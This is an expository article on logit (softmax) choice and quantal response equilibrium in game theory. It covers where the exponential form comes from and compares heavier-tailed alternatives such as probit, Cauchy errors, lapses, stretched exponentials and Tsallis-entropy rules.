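# Softmax choice and heavier-tailed alternatives for predicting how people play games

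## Logit choice, quantal response equilibrium and the meaning of a heavy tail

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each person's payoff depends on the others' actions as well as their own, as when two competing shops set prices. The classical theory assumes that each player works out the expected payoff of every available action, which is its average payoff given how likely the others are to take each of their possible actions, and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. This action is called the player's best response. People in experiments often choose worse actions, so predicting how they will play requires a rule for how often they do so.

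Most researchers use a rule in which the odds of choosing an action fall exponentially with the expected payoff that the action gives up. Economists call it the logit rule and computer scientists call it softmax. The exponential is a strong assumption, and it matters most for large mistakes. It fixes exactly how much rarer a mistake becomes when the payoff it gives up doubles. Other rules make different predictions, and the predicted frequencies of a large mistake can differ by a factor of a thousand.

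### The logit rule

The payoff loss of an action is the expected payoff of the best available action minus the expected payoff of the action itself. A player who follows the logit rule chooses action i with probability

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit the player always takes the best response.

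Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, rewrite the formula as a ratio for computation, which also makes it easier to read. Dividing the probability of an action by the probability of the best action cancels the sums and leaves exp(−λΔ), where Δ is the payoff loss. The logarithm of this ratio is −λΔ, so the log-odds of a mistake against the best action fall linearly with the loss, at rate λ, and do not depend on any third action.

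With two actions and λ = 1, the player chooses the worse action with probability 0.269 when its payoff is 1 lower, 0.0067 when it is 5 lower, and 0.000045 when it is 10 lower. Doubling the loss squares the odds, so odds of 1 to 148 at a loss of 5 become 1 to about 22,000 at a loss of 10. This hardly shows among small losses, where going from 1 to 2 cuts the probability from 0.269 to 0.119. That is one reason researchers can learn so little about large mistakes from data on small ones.

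"Large" here means large relative to 1/λ. Bland and Turocy point out that λ is measured in units of inverse utility, so a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.01 with payoffs in cents. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, observe that under the logit rule, adding a constant to every payoff in a game leaves predicted play unchanged, while multiplying every payoff by a constant changes it. They regard this as awkward, since standard utility theory treats the rescaled payoffs as equivalent, but tolerable if people play differently when the stakes are higher.

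### Quantal response equilibrium

So far we have taken the expected payoffs as given. In a game they depend on how often the other players choose each action, and those players make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every player follows a noisy choice rule and holds correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that if you compute the expected payoffs from its choice probabilities and apply the choice rule to those payoffs, you get the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. Nash equilibrium is the classical solution in which everyone best responds to correct beliefs.

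The definition of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows noisy choice rules other than logit, but in practice the rule is nearly always logit. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observed that most applications assumed it, and Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, still calls logit "by far the most common formulation of QRE".

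*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) illustrates the fixed point with a congestion game in which two players each pick one of two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays V − p on average, where p is the probability that the other player goes there too. When V = 1.2, in the Nash equilibrium where both players behave alike, each goes to location 1 with probability 0.70, because both locations then pay 0.5 on average (1.2 − 0.70 = 0.5).

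If both players follow the logit rule with λ = 2, each chooses location 1 with probability of about 0.57 in equilibrium. When a player expects the other to choose it with that probability, location 1 pays roughly 0.13 more than location 2, and a logit player with that advantage chooses it 57% of the time. The Nash probability of 0.70 is not an equilibrium under this rule, because a player who expects it faces equal payoffs and chooses each location half the time. Nor is 0.50, because location 1 then pays 0.20 more and the player chooses it with probability 0.60. The equilibrium probability rises to 0.64 with λ = 10 and to 0.69, close to Nash, with λ = 100.

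In this example the mistake loses little, so the prediction depends on the middle of the logit curve and gives almost no information about its far end. Much of the evidence that made QRE popular also comes from games with moderate losses. Goeree and colleagues use λ = 0.4 for two laboratory games run by Cooper and co-authors. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating earns less than defecting whatever the other player does. Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation and logit equilibrium predicts about 22%, while the subjects cooperated in 20 to 25% of later rounds. The second is a battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. The probability of giving way is 0.25 in the Nash equilibrium and about 0.4 in the logit equilibrium, and the observed frequency was 0.37.

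These fits are good for a model with one free parameter. But Goeree and colleagues themselves warn that there is no prior reason to expect the precision that fits one experiment to fit another with different subjects and payment methods. It is also unclear what the noise represents. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may have made an error or may be kind, but both count as mistakes when payoff losses are measured in money.

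### From errors to tails

Models of noisy choice usually assume that the player adds a random error to each action's expected payoff and takes the action with the highest total. Haile and colleagues list several possible interpretations of these errors, including mistakes in calculating expected utility and things the player cares about that the researcher has left out. What follows does not depend on which interpretation is correct.

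With two actions the algebra is short. The player chooses the worse action whenever its error exceeds the error on the better action by more than the payoff loss. Write F for the cumulative distribution of that difference between the errors, and assume that F does not change with the payoffs. Then

P(worse action at loss Δ) = 1 − F(Δ)

The right-hand side is the upper tail of the error distribution, and the left-hand side is the choice curve, the frequency of mistakes plotted against their cost. They are the same object. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, build their whole method on this identity: recover the choice curve and you have recovered the error distribution. If F is the logistic distribution, the formula returns the logit rule. (With three or more actions the link is looser, because a choice then depends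 on several error differences at once.)

Nobody can therefore observe the tail of the errors beyond the largest loss in the data. An experiment in which the largest possible loss is 3 can't show how often people make mistakes that lose them 10, however many subjects it has.

A choice rule has a heavier tail than logit over a stated range of losses if the probability of a mistake falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows across that range. On a graph of log-odds against loss, logit is a straight downward line, and a heavier-tailed rule is a curve that flattens out. Normally distributed errors give a lighter tail than logit. If they are scaled to match logit's 0.269 probability of a mistake at a loss of 1, the probability at a loss of 5 is about 0.001, compared with 0.0067 under logit.

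The extreme case of a heavy tail is the lapse, a choice made without regard to payoffs. Sandholm's survey of models of how populations of players evolve describes agents who best respond except that, with probability ε, they pick an action at random. With two actions and ε = 0.10, such an agent chooses the worse one 5% of the time, whether the loss is 1, 5 or 10. Compared with the logit player at λ = 1, this agent errs less than a fifth as often at a loss of 1, seven times as often at a loss of 5, and about eleven hundred times as often at a loss of 10. A heavier tail therefore means that mistakes become rarer more slowly as they get worse, not that there are more mistakes overall. This matters to Sandholm because long-run predictions can depend on the relative odds of very rare events. In one of his coordination games, replacing the lapse rule with logit reverses which convention the population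 settles on.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of the logit rule may mean that it fits the data poorly, that large mistakes are more common than it implies, or that individual people have heavy-tailed errors. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

Logit models often fit poorly for reasons unrelated to the tails of the error distribution. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) addresses the finding that estimates of λ differ by an order of magnitude across similar versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. It proposes letting some actions be more salient than others and leaves the error distribution unchanged. In their own matching pennies experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that participants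 favoured whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. A logit rule that doesn't account for this habit will fail a statistical test, and giving it a heavier tail would not fix the problem.

To show that large mistakes are more common than logit choice predicts, a researcher has to compare how often people make mistakes at small and large losses, and find that the log-odds flatten as the loss grows. Hoelzemann and colleagues report something similar, in that their estimated distribution has more small errors and more extremely large ones than a logistic distribution, and fewer in between.

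Even a finding like that doesn't show whether the heavy tail comes from individual behavior or from pooling people who differ. Suppose that half the people in an experiment follow the logit rule exactly with λ = 0.2 and the other half follow it exactly with λ = 1.8, so the average precision is 1. The table compares how often this mixed population chooses the worse of two actions with how often a population in which everyone has λ = 1 does.

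| Payoff loss | Everyone at λ = 1 | Half at 0.2, half at 1.8 | Single λ that matches the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.135 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.060 | 0.28 |

At a loss of 10, the careful half make almost no mistakes, so almost all the mistakes come from the careless half, and the pooled curve increasingly resembles theirs. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves the general result behind the last column. When people differ in precision, the single precision that reproduces their pooled choices between two actions is lower than their average precision, and the shortfall grows with the payoff gap. An analyst who assumes that everyone is alike will therefore underestimate how rational people are and find a different λ in each game. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* attributes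 the same variation in λ to salience.

The flattening in the table ends at losses much beyond 10, where almost all the mistakes come from the careless half and the log-odds settle into a straight line again, with a slope of 0.2. The definition of a heavier tail therefore needs a stated range. The flattening can last much longer with a continuous spread of precisions. A companion paper, Golman's (2011) *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, considers a population in which each person's chance of a mistake falls exactly exponentially with the loss, and the rates of decline are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. If the rates run from just above 0 to 2, the paper's formula gives a pooled probability of 0.050 at a loss of 5 and 0.025 at a loss of 10. Doubling the loss only halves the frequency of the mistake, even though nobody in the population has a heavy tail.

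Such curves can come from differences between people, but also from a single player who sometimes misjudges the payoffs. For example, a player with λ = 1 might misread the situation one time in twenty and see two equally good actions where one is worse by 10. That player picks the worse action about 2.5% of the time, over five hundred times the logit rate, although every choice obeys the logit rule given what the player believed at the time. Osawa studies a more systematic version, in which players estimate payoffs from a small sample of other people's actions and then apply the logit rule to the estimates. Sampling adds noise and also tilts choice towards actions whose estimated payoffs vary more, so even a large population of such players behaves differently from a logit population facing the true payoffs.

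The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting how often a crowd will make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoffs, because the pooled curve is enough. But that curve can be badly wrong about what one particular person will do, or what the same crowd will do once its careless members have dropped out. Pooled and individual tests have given different results in practice. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used a test that left the shape of the errors open. The test rejected QRE on the combined data from a set of matching pennies games, but could not reject noisy best response for over half of the subjects when they were tested individually. Part of that difference may be due to lower statistical power in the individual tests, since one subject makes far fewer choices than the whole group.

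## Why the exponential form is assumed

The logit formula is older than its use for human choice. *London Calling*, an essay on statistical models of chess, points out that physicists already had it in 1883 from the work of Gibbs and Boltzmann. The essay also finds that the formula predicts chess moves badly. Economists and psychologists have since derived it in their own ways. In each derivation the exponential form comes from one assumption, and if people don't satisfy that assumption, the derivation gives no reason to think that large mistakes are exponentially rare.

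### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Someone who picks tea over coffee two to one should still pick tea twice as often as coffee when juice is available too. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce proved that, if people choose every option at least occasionally, IIA holds exactly when each option i has a positive weight Vᵢ such that

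P(i) = Vᵢ / Σⱼ Vⱼ

IIA by itself doesn't require an exponential or restrict how the weights depend on payoffs. An analyst can write an option's weight as exp(v) and call v its utility, but Breitmoser (2018) observes in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* that any other one-to-one function with positive values would work equally well.

The exponential comes in with the assumption that adding the same constant to every payoff leaves choice unchanged. Suppose also that only payoffs matter, and not the actions' names. The odds between two actions then depend only on the difference between their payoffs. Write h(Δ) for the odds of choosing an action against one that pays Δ more, and take three actions that pay 10, 5 and 0. By IIA, the odds within each pair are the same whether or not the third action is available, so they multiply along the chain:

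h(10) = h(5) × h(5)

The same argument gives h(x + y) = h(x)h(y) for any two losses. If choice responds continuously to payoffs and favours higher ones, the only solution is h(Δ) = exp(−λΔ), which is the logit rule. The odds at a loss of 5 therefore determine the odds at a loss of 10, even if no one has observed a mistake that large.

The chain also implies that a rule with a heavier tail must violate either invariance to added constants or IIA. If the odds were 1 to 148 at a loss of 5 but only 1 to 1,000 at a loss of 10, they would have to depend either on the level of payoffs as well as the difference, or on which other actions were available. The power rule, for example, satisfies IIA but is not invariant to added constants.

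Breitmoser cites findings that behaviour in experiments hardly depends on participants' income or wealth, and takes them as support for invariance to constants. But this evidence is about money outside the experiment, and the argument also requires the choice between 0 and 5 to resemble the choice between 5 and 10 within the same experiment. Breitmoser derives this by adding two axioms, that labels don't matter and that the payoffs of third options don't matter, and reports that typical experiments violate both.

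The same review finds that multiplying the stakes changes behaviour very little in several standard bargaining and trust games. Under logit with a fixed λ, larger stakes should make choices sharper. Breitmoser therefore prefers contextual logit, Wilcox's rule of dividing λ by the range of payoffs in the situation. The curve is then exponential only within a single situation. In two-action games the loss from an error equals the whole range, so a player who errs 27% of the time when the loss is 1 also errs 27% of the time when it is 10. An analyst who pooled data from those two games would see a very heavy tail.

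### Random errors with a Gumbel distribution

The derivation most familiar to economists starts from random errors added to the payoffs, with an independent error for each action. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces this idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who used normally distributed errors. To get logit, the errors must follow the Gumbel distribution, for which

P(error ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−λt))

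Suppose that action A pays Δ more than action B. The player chooses B when B's error exceeds A's error by more than Δ. If B's error is t, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−λ(t−Δ))). Now write s for e^(−λt), which turns that probability into exp(−s·e^(λΔ)). When t follows the Gumbel distribution, s has density e^(−s) on the positive numbers, so averaging over B's possible errors gives

P(B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s·e^(λΔ)) e^(−s) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(λΔ))

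This is the logit probability of choosing the worse action.

The exponential form follows from the assumption that errors have a Gumbel distribution. For large t, the probability that a Gumbel error exceeds t is approximately e^(−λt), so the probability of a large mistake also falls exponentially with the payoff loss. With a different error distribution, it would fall at a different rate.

McFadden's argument for the Gumbel distribution is that, among independent errors with a common distribution, only Gumbel errors reproduce Luce's rule. The case for them is therefore again a case for IIA. They have little independent support as a description of what happens in someone's head. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that errors of this shape have no "clear economic or psychological justification".

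McFadden's model does not require people to make mistakes. A person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes, each of whom maximises perfectly. The tail of the distribution then describes how much tastes vary across the population. McFadden later described the model in ACCESS Magazine as "a practical way to implement these ideas in empirical models". That is a reasonable basis for predicting how many commuters will take the train, but a weak one for claiming that an individual player's large errors are exponentially rare.

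### A cost of choosing precisely

Another derivation has the player choose the probabilities themselves. Choosing precisely takes effort, and the player weighs that effort against the payoff. The usual measure of imprecision is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The player maximises

Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/λ) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier μ for that constraint, the Lagrangian is

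L = Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/λ) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

uᵢ − (1/λ)(log pᵢ + 1) − μ = 0

and therefore log pᵢ = λuᵢ − (1 + λμ). The bracket is the same for every action, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(λuᵢ).

The exponential form comes from the logarithm in the entropy formula. Each tenfold reduction in a mistake's probability adds 2.3/λ (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10) to the marginal penalty for reducing it further, so a player makes one mistake ten times rarer than another only if it loses 2.3/λ more. Under a different entropy formula, the marginal penalty may climb faster than the logarithm as a probability approaches zero, which makes large mistakes more common than under logit. If it stays finite, sufficiently large mistakes never happen.

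Some researchers intend the entropy cost as a claim about minds. Matějka and McKay credit Stahl, and later Mattsson and Weibull, with versions in which players must exert effort to avoid trembling-hand mistakes. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) connect an entropy cost to normalisation, a computation that neuroscientists have found in the brain's representation of value. Others use entropy mainly as a flexible device. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applies a related construction to the prisoner's dilemma and obtains both logit QRE and Nash equilibrium as limiting cases. Even if the brain normalises values, the cost of avoiding a one-in-a-thousand mistake need not rise logarithmically, and the tail depends on how that cost rises.

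### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay give the most complete account of where the noise comes from. Their decision maker has prior beliefs about the payoffs but doesn't know them, and can acquire any information before choosing. The model subtracts from the payoff an amount proportional to the expected fall in Shannon entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to get that information. Economists call this rational inattention.

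It would be wasteful to pay for two different signals that lead to the same action, so the decision maker buys only enough information to pick an action. The cost then depends only on how strongly the choice varies with the true payoffs. If Pᵢ is the probability of choosing action i given the true payoffs, and P⁰ᵢ is its average over everything the decision maker initially thought possible, the cost is the average of (1/λ) Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/P⁰ᵢ). The Lagrangian is the same as before except that log(Pᵢ/P⁰ᵢ) replaces log Pᵢ, and the solution is

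Pᵢ = P⁰ᵢ exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

(Matějka and McKay write λ for the cost of information, the inverse of the precision used here.) The result is a logit rule weighted by how often the decision maker chooses each action overall. If the actions look identical in advance, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to plain logit.

The weights can matter a lot. Suppose λ = 1 and the decision maker believes that A pays 5 more than B with probability 0.9 and 5 less with probability 0.1. Solving the formula gives P⁰ = 0.905 for A. When A is worse, the decision maker chooses it 6.1% of the time, about nine times the plain logit rate of 0.67%. When B is worse, the decision maker chooses it 0.07% of the time. The average error rate is 0.67%, as under plain logit, but most of the errors occur when A is unexpectedly worse. For fixed weights, the log-odds of an error still fall linearly as the loss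 grows, so the weights shift the logit curve without giving it a heavier tail.

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost function. The total cost need not be proportional to the amount of information acquired, because only the marginal cost affects the choice probabilities, but information must be measured using Shannon entropy. Breitmoser objects that Shannon entropy belongs to a large family of measures and that nothing in behaviour singles it out.

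Rational inattention is also difficult to apply to games because it implies that nobody chooses an action they know to be worse than another in every state. A player who understands the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma and cares only about money knows that cooperating pays less whatever the other player does, and so should never cooperate. Logit equilibrium predicts about 22% cooperation, and anyone who defends that prediction with rational inattention has to explain what the players were still uncertain about.

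### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to logit is the one the economist Gérard Debreu raised against IIA in 1960. In the usual telling, a commuter is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. IIA requires the odds between the train and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options must get a probability of 1/3. This raises the probability of taking a bus from 1/2 to 2/3. But a bus's colour shouldn't affect how often the commuter takes the train, so a more sensible prediction is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

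The same thing happens to mistakes in games. A logit player with λ = 1 who chooses between A and an action B that pays 1 less chooses B 27% of the time. If the experimenter lists B twice under different names, the player chooses B under one name or the other 42% of the time. This may change other players' best responses, and therefore the whole equilibrium.

Replacing the exponential with a heavier-tailed form wouldn't solve this problem. If the errors are independent and share one distribution, three equally good options get 1/3 each by symmetry, whatever that distribution is. McFadden makes the more general point that no rule can avoid the problem if it depends only on each option's average value and not on how similar the options are.

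Letting similar options share their errors does help. In McFadden's example of two bicycles and a pony, anyone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without that restriction. Rational inattention also handles duplicate options sensibly, because a decision maker who knows that two buses are the same treats them as one option.

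Researchers disagree about how much violations of IIA matter in the laboratory. Breitmoser thinks IIA is an acceptable assumption there, because experimenters rarely offer redundant options and most of the contrary evidence comes from studies designed to look for similarity effects. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* cites violations in games as well, including the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse one is added. No model in which people maximise payoffs plus random errors can produce this effect if the errors keep the same distribution when the option is added, so it is evidence against logit's rivals too. Ordinary experiments are also poorly suited to resolving the disagreement. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* explains that Luce's original characterisation requires data on choices from every possible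 set of options, which is often infeasible to collect.

### Unrelated decisions

More recently, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) derived logit without assuming IIA in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*. They consider pairs of decisions whose payoffs add up, such as two quiz questions with a separate prize for each. They assume that small changes in payoffs have small effects and that a better-paid action is at least as likely as a worse-paid one, so actions with equal payoffs are equally likely. They also assume that people choose in each decision as if the other were absent, and that the two choices are statistically independent.

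The exponential form appears even in a small example with two independent decisions. In the first, a person chooses a payoff of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. In the second, they choose a payoff of 0 or 1 with probabilities q₀ and q₁. The two ways to get a total of 1 must be equally likely, so p₁q₀ = p₀q₁. The same holds for the two ways to get a total of 2, so p₂q₀ = p₁q₁. Both p₁/p₀ and p₂/p₁ therefore equal q₁/q₀, which means that each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds by the same factor. This makes the probabilities exponential in payoff, because the exponential function turns sums into products.

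These seemingly mild assumptions tightly restrict how people can choose. For example, if someone choosing among payoffs of 0, 2 and 7 takes the worst one 5% of the time, they must take the best one 83.8% of the time. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025), the same researchers extend the approach to games and arrive at logit QRE with a single precision parameter.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because someone who is tired or confused during one quiz question is probably tired or confused during the next. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that if choices may be correlated and the other assumptions stay the same, the possible rules are exactly the mixtures of logits. The 83.8% is then a minimum. A mixture can include lapses, when the precision is zero, so the weaker assumptions allow curves that flatten at large losses. They also make a testable prediction. When payoffs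 are a single quantity such as money, mistakes in unrelated decisions can't be negatively correlated, and they are uncorrelated only if the precision never varies. This derivation therefore supports logit for one person in a steady state of mind and mixtures for nearly everyone else.

### The practical case for logit

Most people who use logit in games don't rely on any of these derivations. They need a rule that works for any payoff table, and the simplest alternative, Luce's original ratio rule, doesn't. It sets the probability of an action to its payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that this fails when payoffs are negative, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the prediction. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the better action gets a probability of 67%, but adding 10 to both lowers it to 52%, although the strategic situation is the same.

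Replacing payoffs with their exponentials solves both problems. Nash equilibrium is the limit for large λ, so researchers can use that one parameter to measure how far their data lie from equilibrium. Every action also has a positive probability, which matters for estimation because a single observation of an action that a theory rules out reduces the likelihood of the data to zero.

A model with normally distributed errors shares these advantages with logit. It allows any payoffs, gives every action some probability, needs only one parameter and approaches best response as the errors shrink. Goeree and colleagues stress that QRE makes sharp predictions from independent, identically distributed errors of any shape. Logit stood out in the 1970s because it was easy to compute. McFadden reported in 1976 that models with correlated normal errors were impractical with more than four options, while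 logit needed only a few exponentials. Computers have made this advantage much less important, though a formula that one can write down and differentiate still saves work.

The exponential form makes λ easy to estimate, but the estimate can't distinguish a few large mistakes from many small ones. If the analyst takes the expected payoffs as given, the likelihood has a single peak, at the λ for which the predicted average payoff equals the observed one. The estimate therefore depends on people's choices only through their total payoff. Suppose that two people each make 1,000 choices in which a mistake loses 1 and another 1,000 in which it loses 10. The first makes 269 small mistakes and no large ones. The second makes 169 small mistakes and ten large ones. Both lose 269 in total, so both get an estimated λ of about 1, although the second makes large mistakes over two hundred times as often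 as a logit player with that λ would.

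## Choice rules with heavier tails

Under the logit rule, the frequency of a small mistake determines the frequency of a large one. Other rules relate the two frequencies differently. The table compares logit with eight of these rules for a player choosing between two actions. Under every rule in the table, the player picks the worse action 26.9% of the time when it pays 1 less, as logit predicts at λ = 1.

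| Choice rule | Loss of 2 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis entropy, q = 2 (sparsemax) | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal errors (probit) | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.0000000004 |
| Power rule, best payoff of 20 | 0.114 | 0.0037 | 0.0000014 |
| Logit | 0.119 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Logit with a 5% lapse rate | 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Tsallis entropy, q = 1/2 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Cauchy errors | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0.036 |
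| Logit players with exponentially distributed λ | 0.178 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Stretched exponential, c = 1/2 | 0.196 | 0.097 | 0.041 |

Some of these rules are hard to tell apart at a loss of 2. Probit predicts mistakes 10.9% of the time and logit 11.9%, and an experimenter would need roughly 4,000 choices at that loss to tell them apart reliably. At a loss of 10, logit predicts more than 100,000 times as many mistakes as probit, and adding a 5% lapse rate to logit multiplies its predicted mistake rate by 550.

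### Normal and Cauchy errors

The most direct way to change the tail is to change the distribution of the random errors that the player adds to the payoffs. With two actions, any distribution of the difference between the errors gives a choice rule.

If the errors are normal, the rule is probit:

P(worse action) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. To match logit at a loss of 1, σ must be 1.62. The normal density falls exponentially with the square of the distance from its centre, so when a large loss doubles, the odds of the mistake fall to roughly their fourth power, compared with their square under logit.

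Cauchy errors are at the other extreme. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but it produces an enormous value every so often, so often in fact that it has no mean or variance. The difference between two independent Cauchy errors is also Cauchy, and the rule is

P(worse action) = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(Δ/γ)

where γ sets the width and equals 1.13 in the table. For large losses this is close to γ/(πΔ), so doubling the loss only halves the frequency of the mistake. A tail of this kind, which falls as a power of the loss, is called a power law.

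Definitions of QRE often require the errors to have a mean of zero, but Cauchy errors have no mean. Golman points out that an equilibrium exists without this requirement, because the fixed-point argument doesn't depend on it. *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel* (2019) builds a choice model on Student's t distribution, which is the Cauchy distribution when its "degrees of freedom" parameter, ν, equals 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. The frequency of a large mistake falls in inverse proportion to the loss raised to the power ν. An analyst can estimate ν instead of fixing the weight of the tail in advance, although only data on large losses will help much with the estimate.

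### Lapses

A lapse rule keeps logit and adds a fixed probability ε that the player ignores the payoffs and picks one of the K available actions at random:

P(i) = ε/K + (1 − ε) exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

This rule describes someone who usually pays attention but occasionally misclicks or drifts off. In the table, ε is 5%, and λ is raised slightly to 1.06 to keep the total mistake rate at 26.9% for a loss of 1. Beyond a loss of about 3.4, more than half of the mistakes are lapses, and the mistake rate quickly flattens towards a floor of 2.5%.

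Even very rare lapses make large mistakes much more likely. With a 1% lapse rate, the player makes a mistake that loses 10 about 0.5% of the time, over a hundred times the logit figure. The floor also depends on the number of actions. With 100 actions, a 5% lapse rate gives each one a floor of only 0.05%, so the same inattentive player seems to have a much lower floor when an analyst looks at the actions one by one.

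A population in which everyone lapses 5% of the time has the same pooled choice curve as one in which 5% of people always choose at random and the rest never lapse. An analyst can tell them apart only by following individuals. Almost everyone in the first population will eventually make a terrible choice, while in the second, the people who choose at random make terrible choices half the time and hardly anyone else makes them.

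The previous section showed that any rule with a heavier tail than logit must give up either invariance to added constants or the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A rule with lapses gives up IIA. Suppose that only actions A and B are available, and A pays 1 more than B. The player in the table then prefers A by odds of 2.7 to 1. Now add an action that pays 10 more than A. The player chooses A and B about 1.7% of the time each, almost always through a lapse, so the odds between them are nearly even. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) criticizes a popular reinforcement learning rule, which takes the best action except for occasional random picks, for violating IIA in the same way. It is less clear that this is a fault in a model of people. An attentive player will hardly ever choose A or B when a far better action is available, so it seems reasonable that we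 can learn little from the few remaining choices about which of the two the player prefers.

### Stretched exponentials

Another option is to keep the exponential but make it respond less than proportionally to the loss. In a stretched exponential rule, the odds of a mistake against the best action are

exp(−(Δ/s)^c)

where s sets the scale and c the shape. At c = 1 this is logit. With c below 1 the tail is heavier, because doubling the loss raises the odds to the power 2^c, which is about 1.41 when c = 1/2. Under the rule in the table, a loss has to reach 100 before the mistake becomes as rare as logit makes it at a loss of 10. (The computer scientist Kenneth Regan fits chess moves with a different form again, a double-logarithm rule.)

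At a loss of 5, the stretched exponential gives the highest mistake probability of any rule in the table. At a loss of 100, it gives 0.000045, compared with 0.0036 for Cauchy errors and 0.025 for lapses. As the loss grows, any power law eventually gives a higher mistake probability than the stretched exponential, and a lapse rate eventually gives a higher one than any power law.

A drawback of choosing c below 1 is that the curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the rule predicts that players respond strongly to tiny differences. At a loss of 0.01, the rule with c = 1/2 predicts a mistake 47.5% of the time, while logit predicts 49.8%. At a loss of 10, the c = 1/2 rule still predicts a mistake 4% of the time, which is strange for someone so sensitive to a difference of 0.01.

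Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, applies the same formula to games, but with c of 1 or more. When c is above 1, the tail is thinner than logit's. Compte is interested in players who are satisfied with any action that is good enough. When c is large, they choose almost evenly among the actions within a certain distance of the best and almost never choose the others. Even at c = 2, a formula set to match the table at a loss of 1 would give odds of one in 72 billion for a mistake that loses 5.

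### Tsallis entropy

In one derivation of logit, players choose their own probabilities and pay a cost for precision, which Shannon entropy measures. Tsallis entropy, which comes from statistical physics, generalises Shannon's formula with a parameter q:

(1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1)

This approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. Suppose that the player maximises the average payoff plus κ times this entropy, where a larger κ means that precision costs more. As before, set the derivative for each probability equal to zero, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities add up to 1. At q = 1/2 the condition is

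uᵢ + κ/√pᵢ = μ

and therefore pᵢ = κ²/(μ − uᵢ)². For a very bad action, μ − uᵢ is close to the payoff loss plus a constant, so the probability falls with the square of the loss. The reason is that κ/√p, the marginal penalty for making a mistake rarer, climbs much faster than a logarithm as p approaches zero. For any q between 0 and 1, the probability falls as the loss to the power 1/(1 − q).

At q = 2 the condition is uᵢ − 2κpᵢ = μ, and the probability is a straight line in the payoff:

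pᵢ = (uᵢ − μ)/(2κ), or zero if this is negative

The marginal penalty is now finite at p = 0, so the player never chooses sufficiently bad actions. Computer scientists call this rule sparsemax. In the table, the probability of a mistake reaches exactly zero at a loss of 2.16. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the rule with seven options whose values run from 2.5 down to −1. Softmax gives all seven some probability, including about 1.5% for the worst, while sparsemax gives probability only to the top two. Sparsemax is useful for a machine that should ignore irrelevant options, but it is a risky model of people, who may well choose actions that it rules out.

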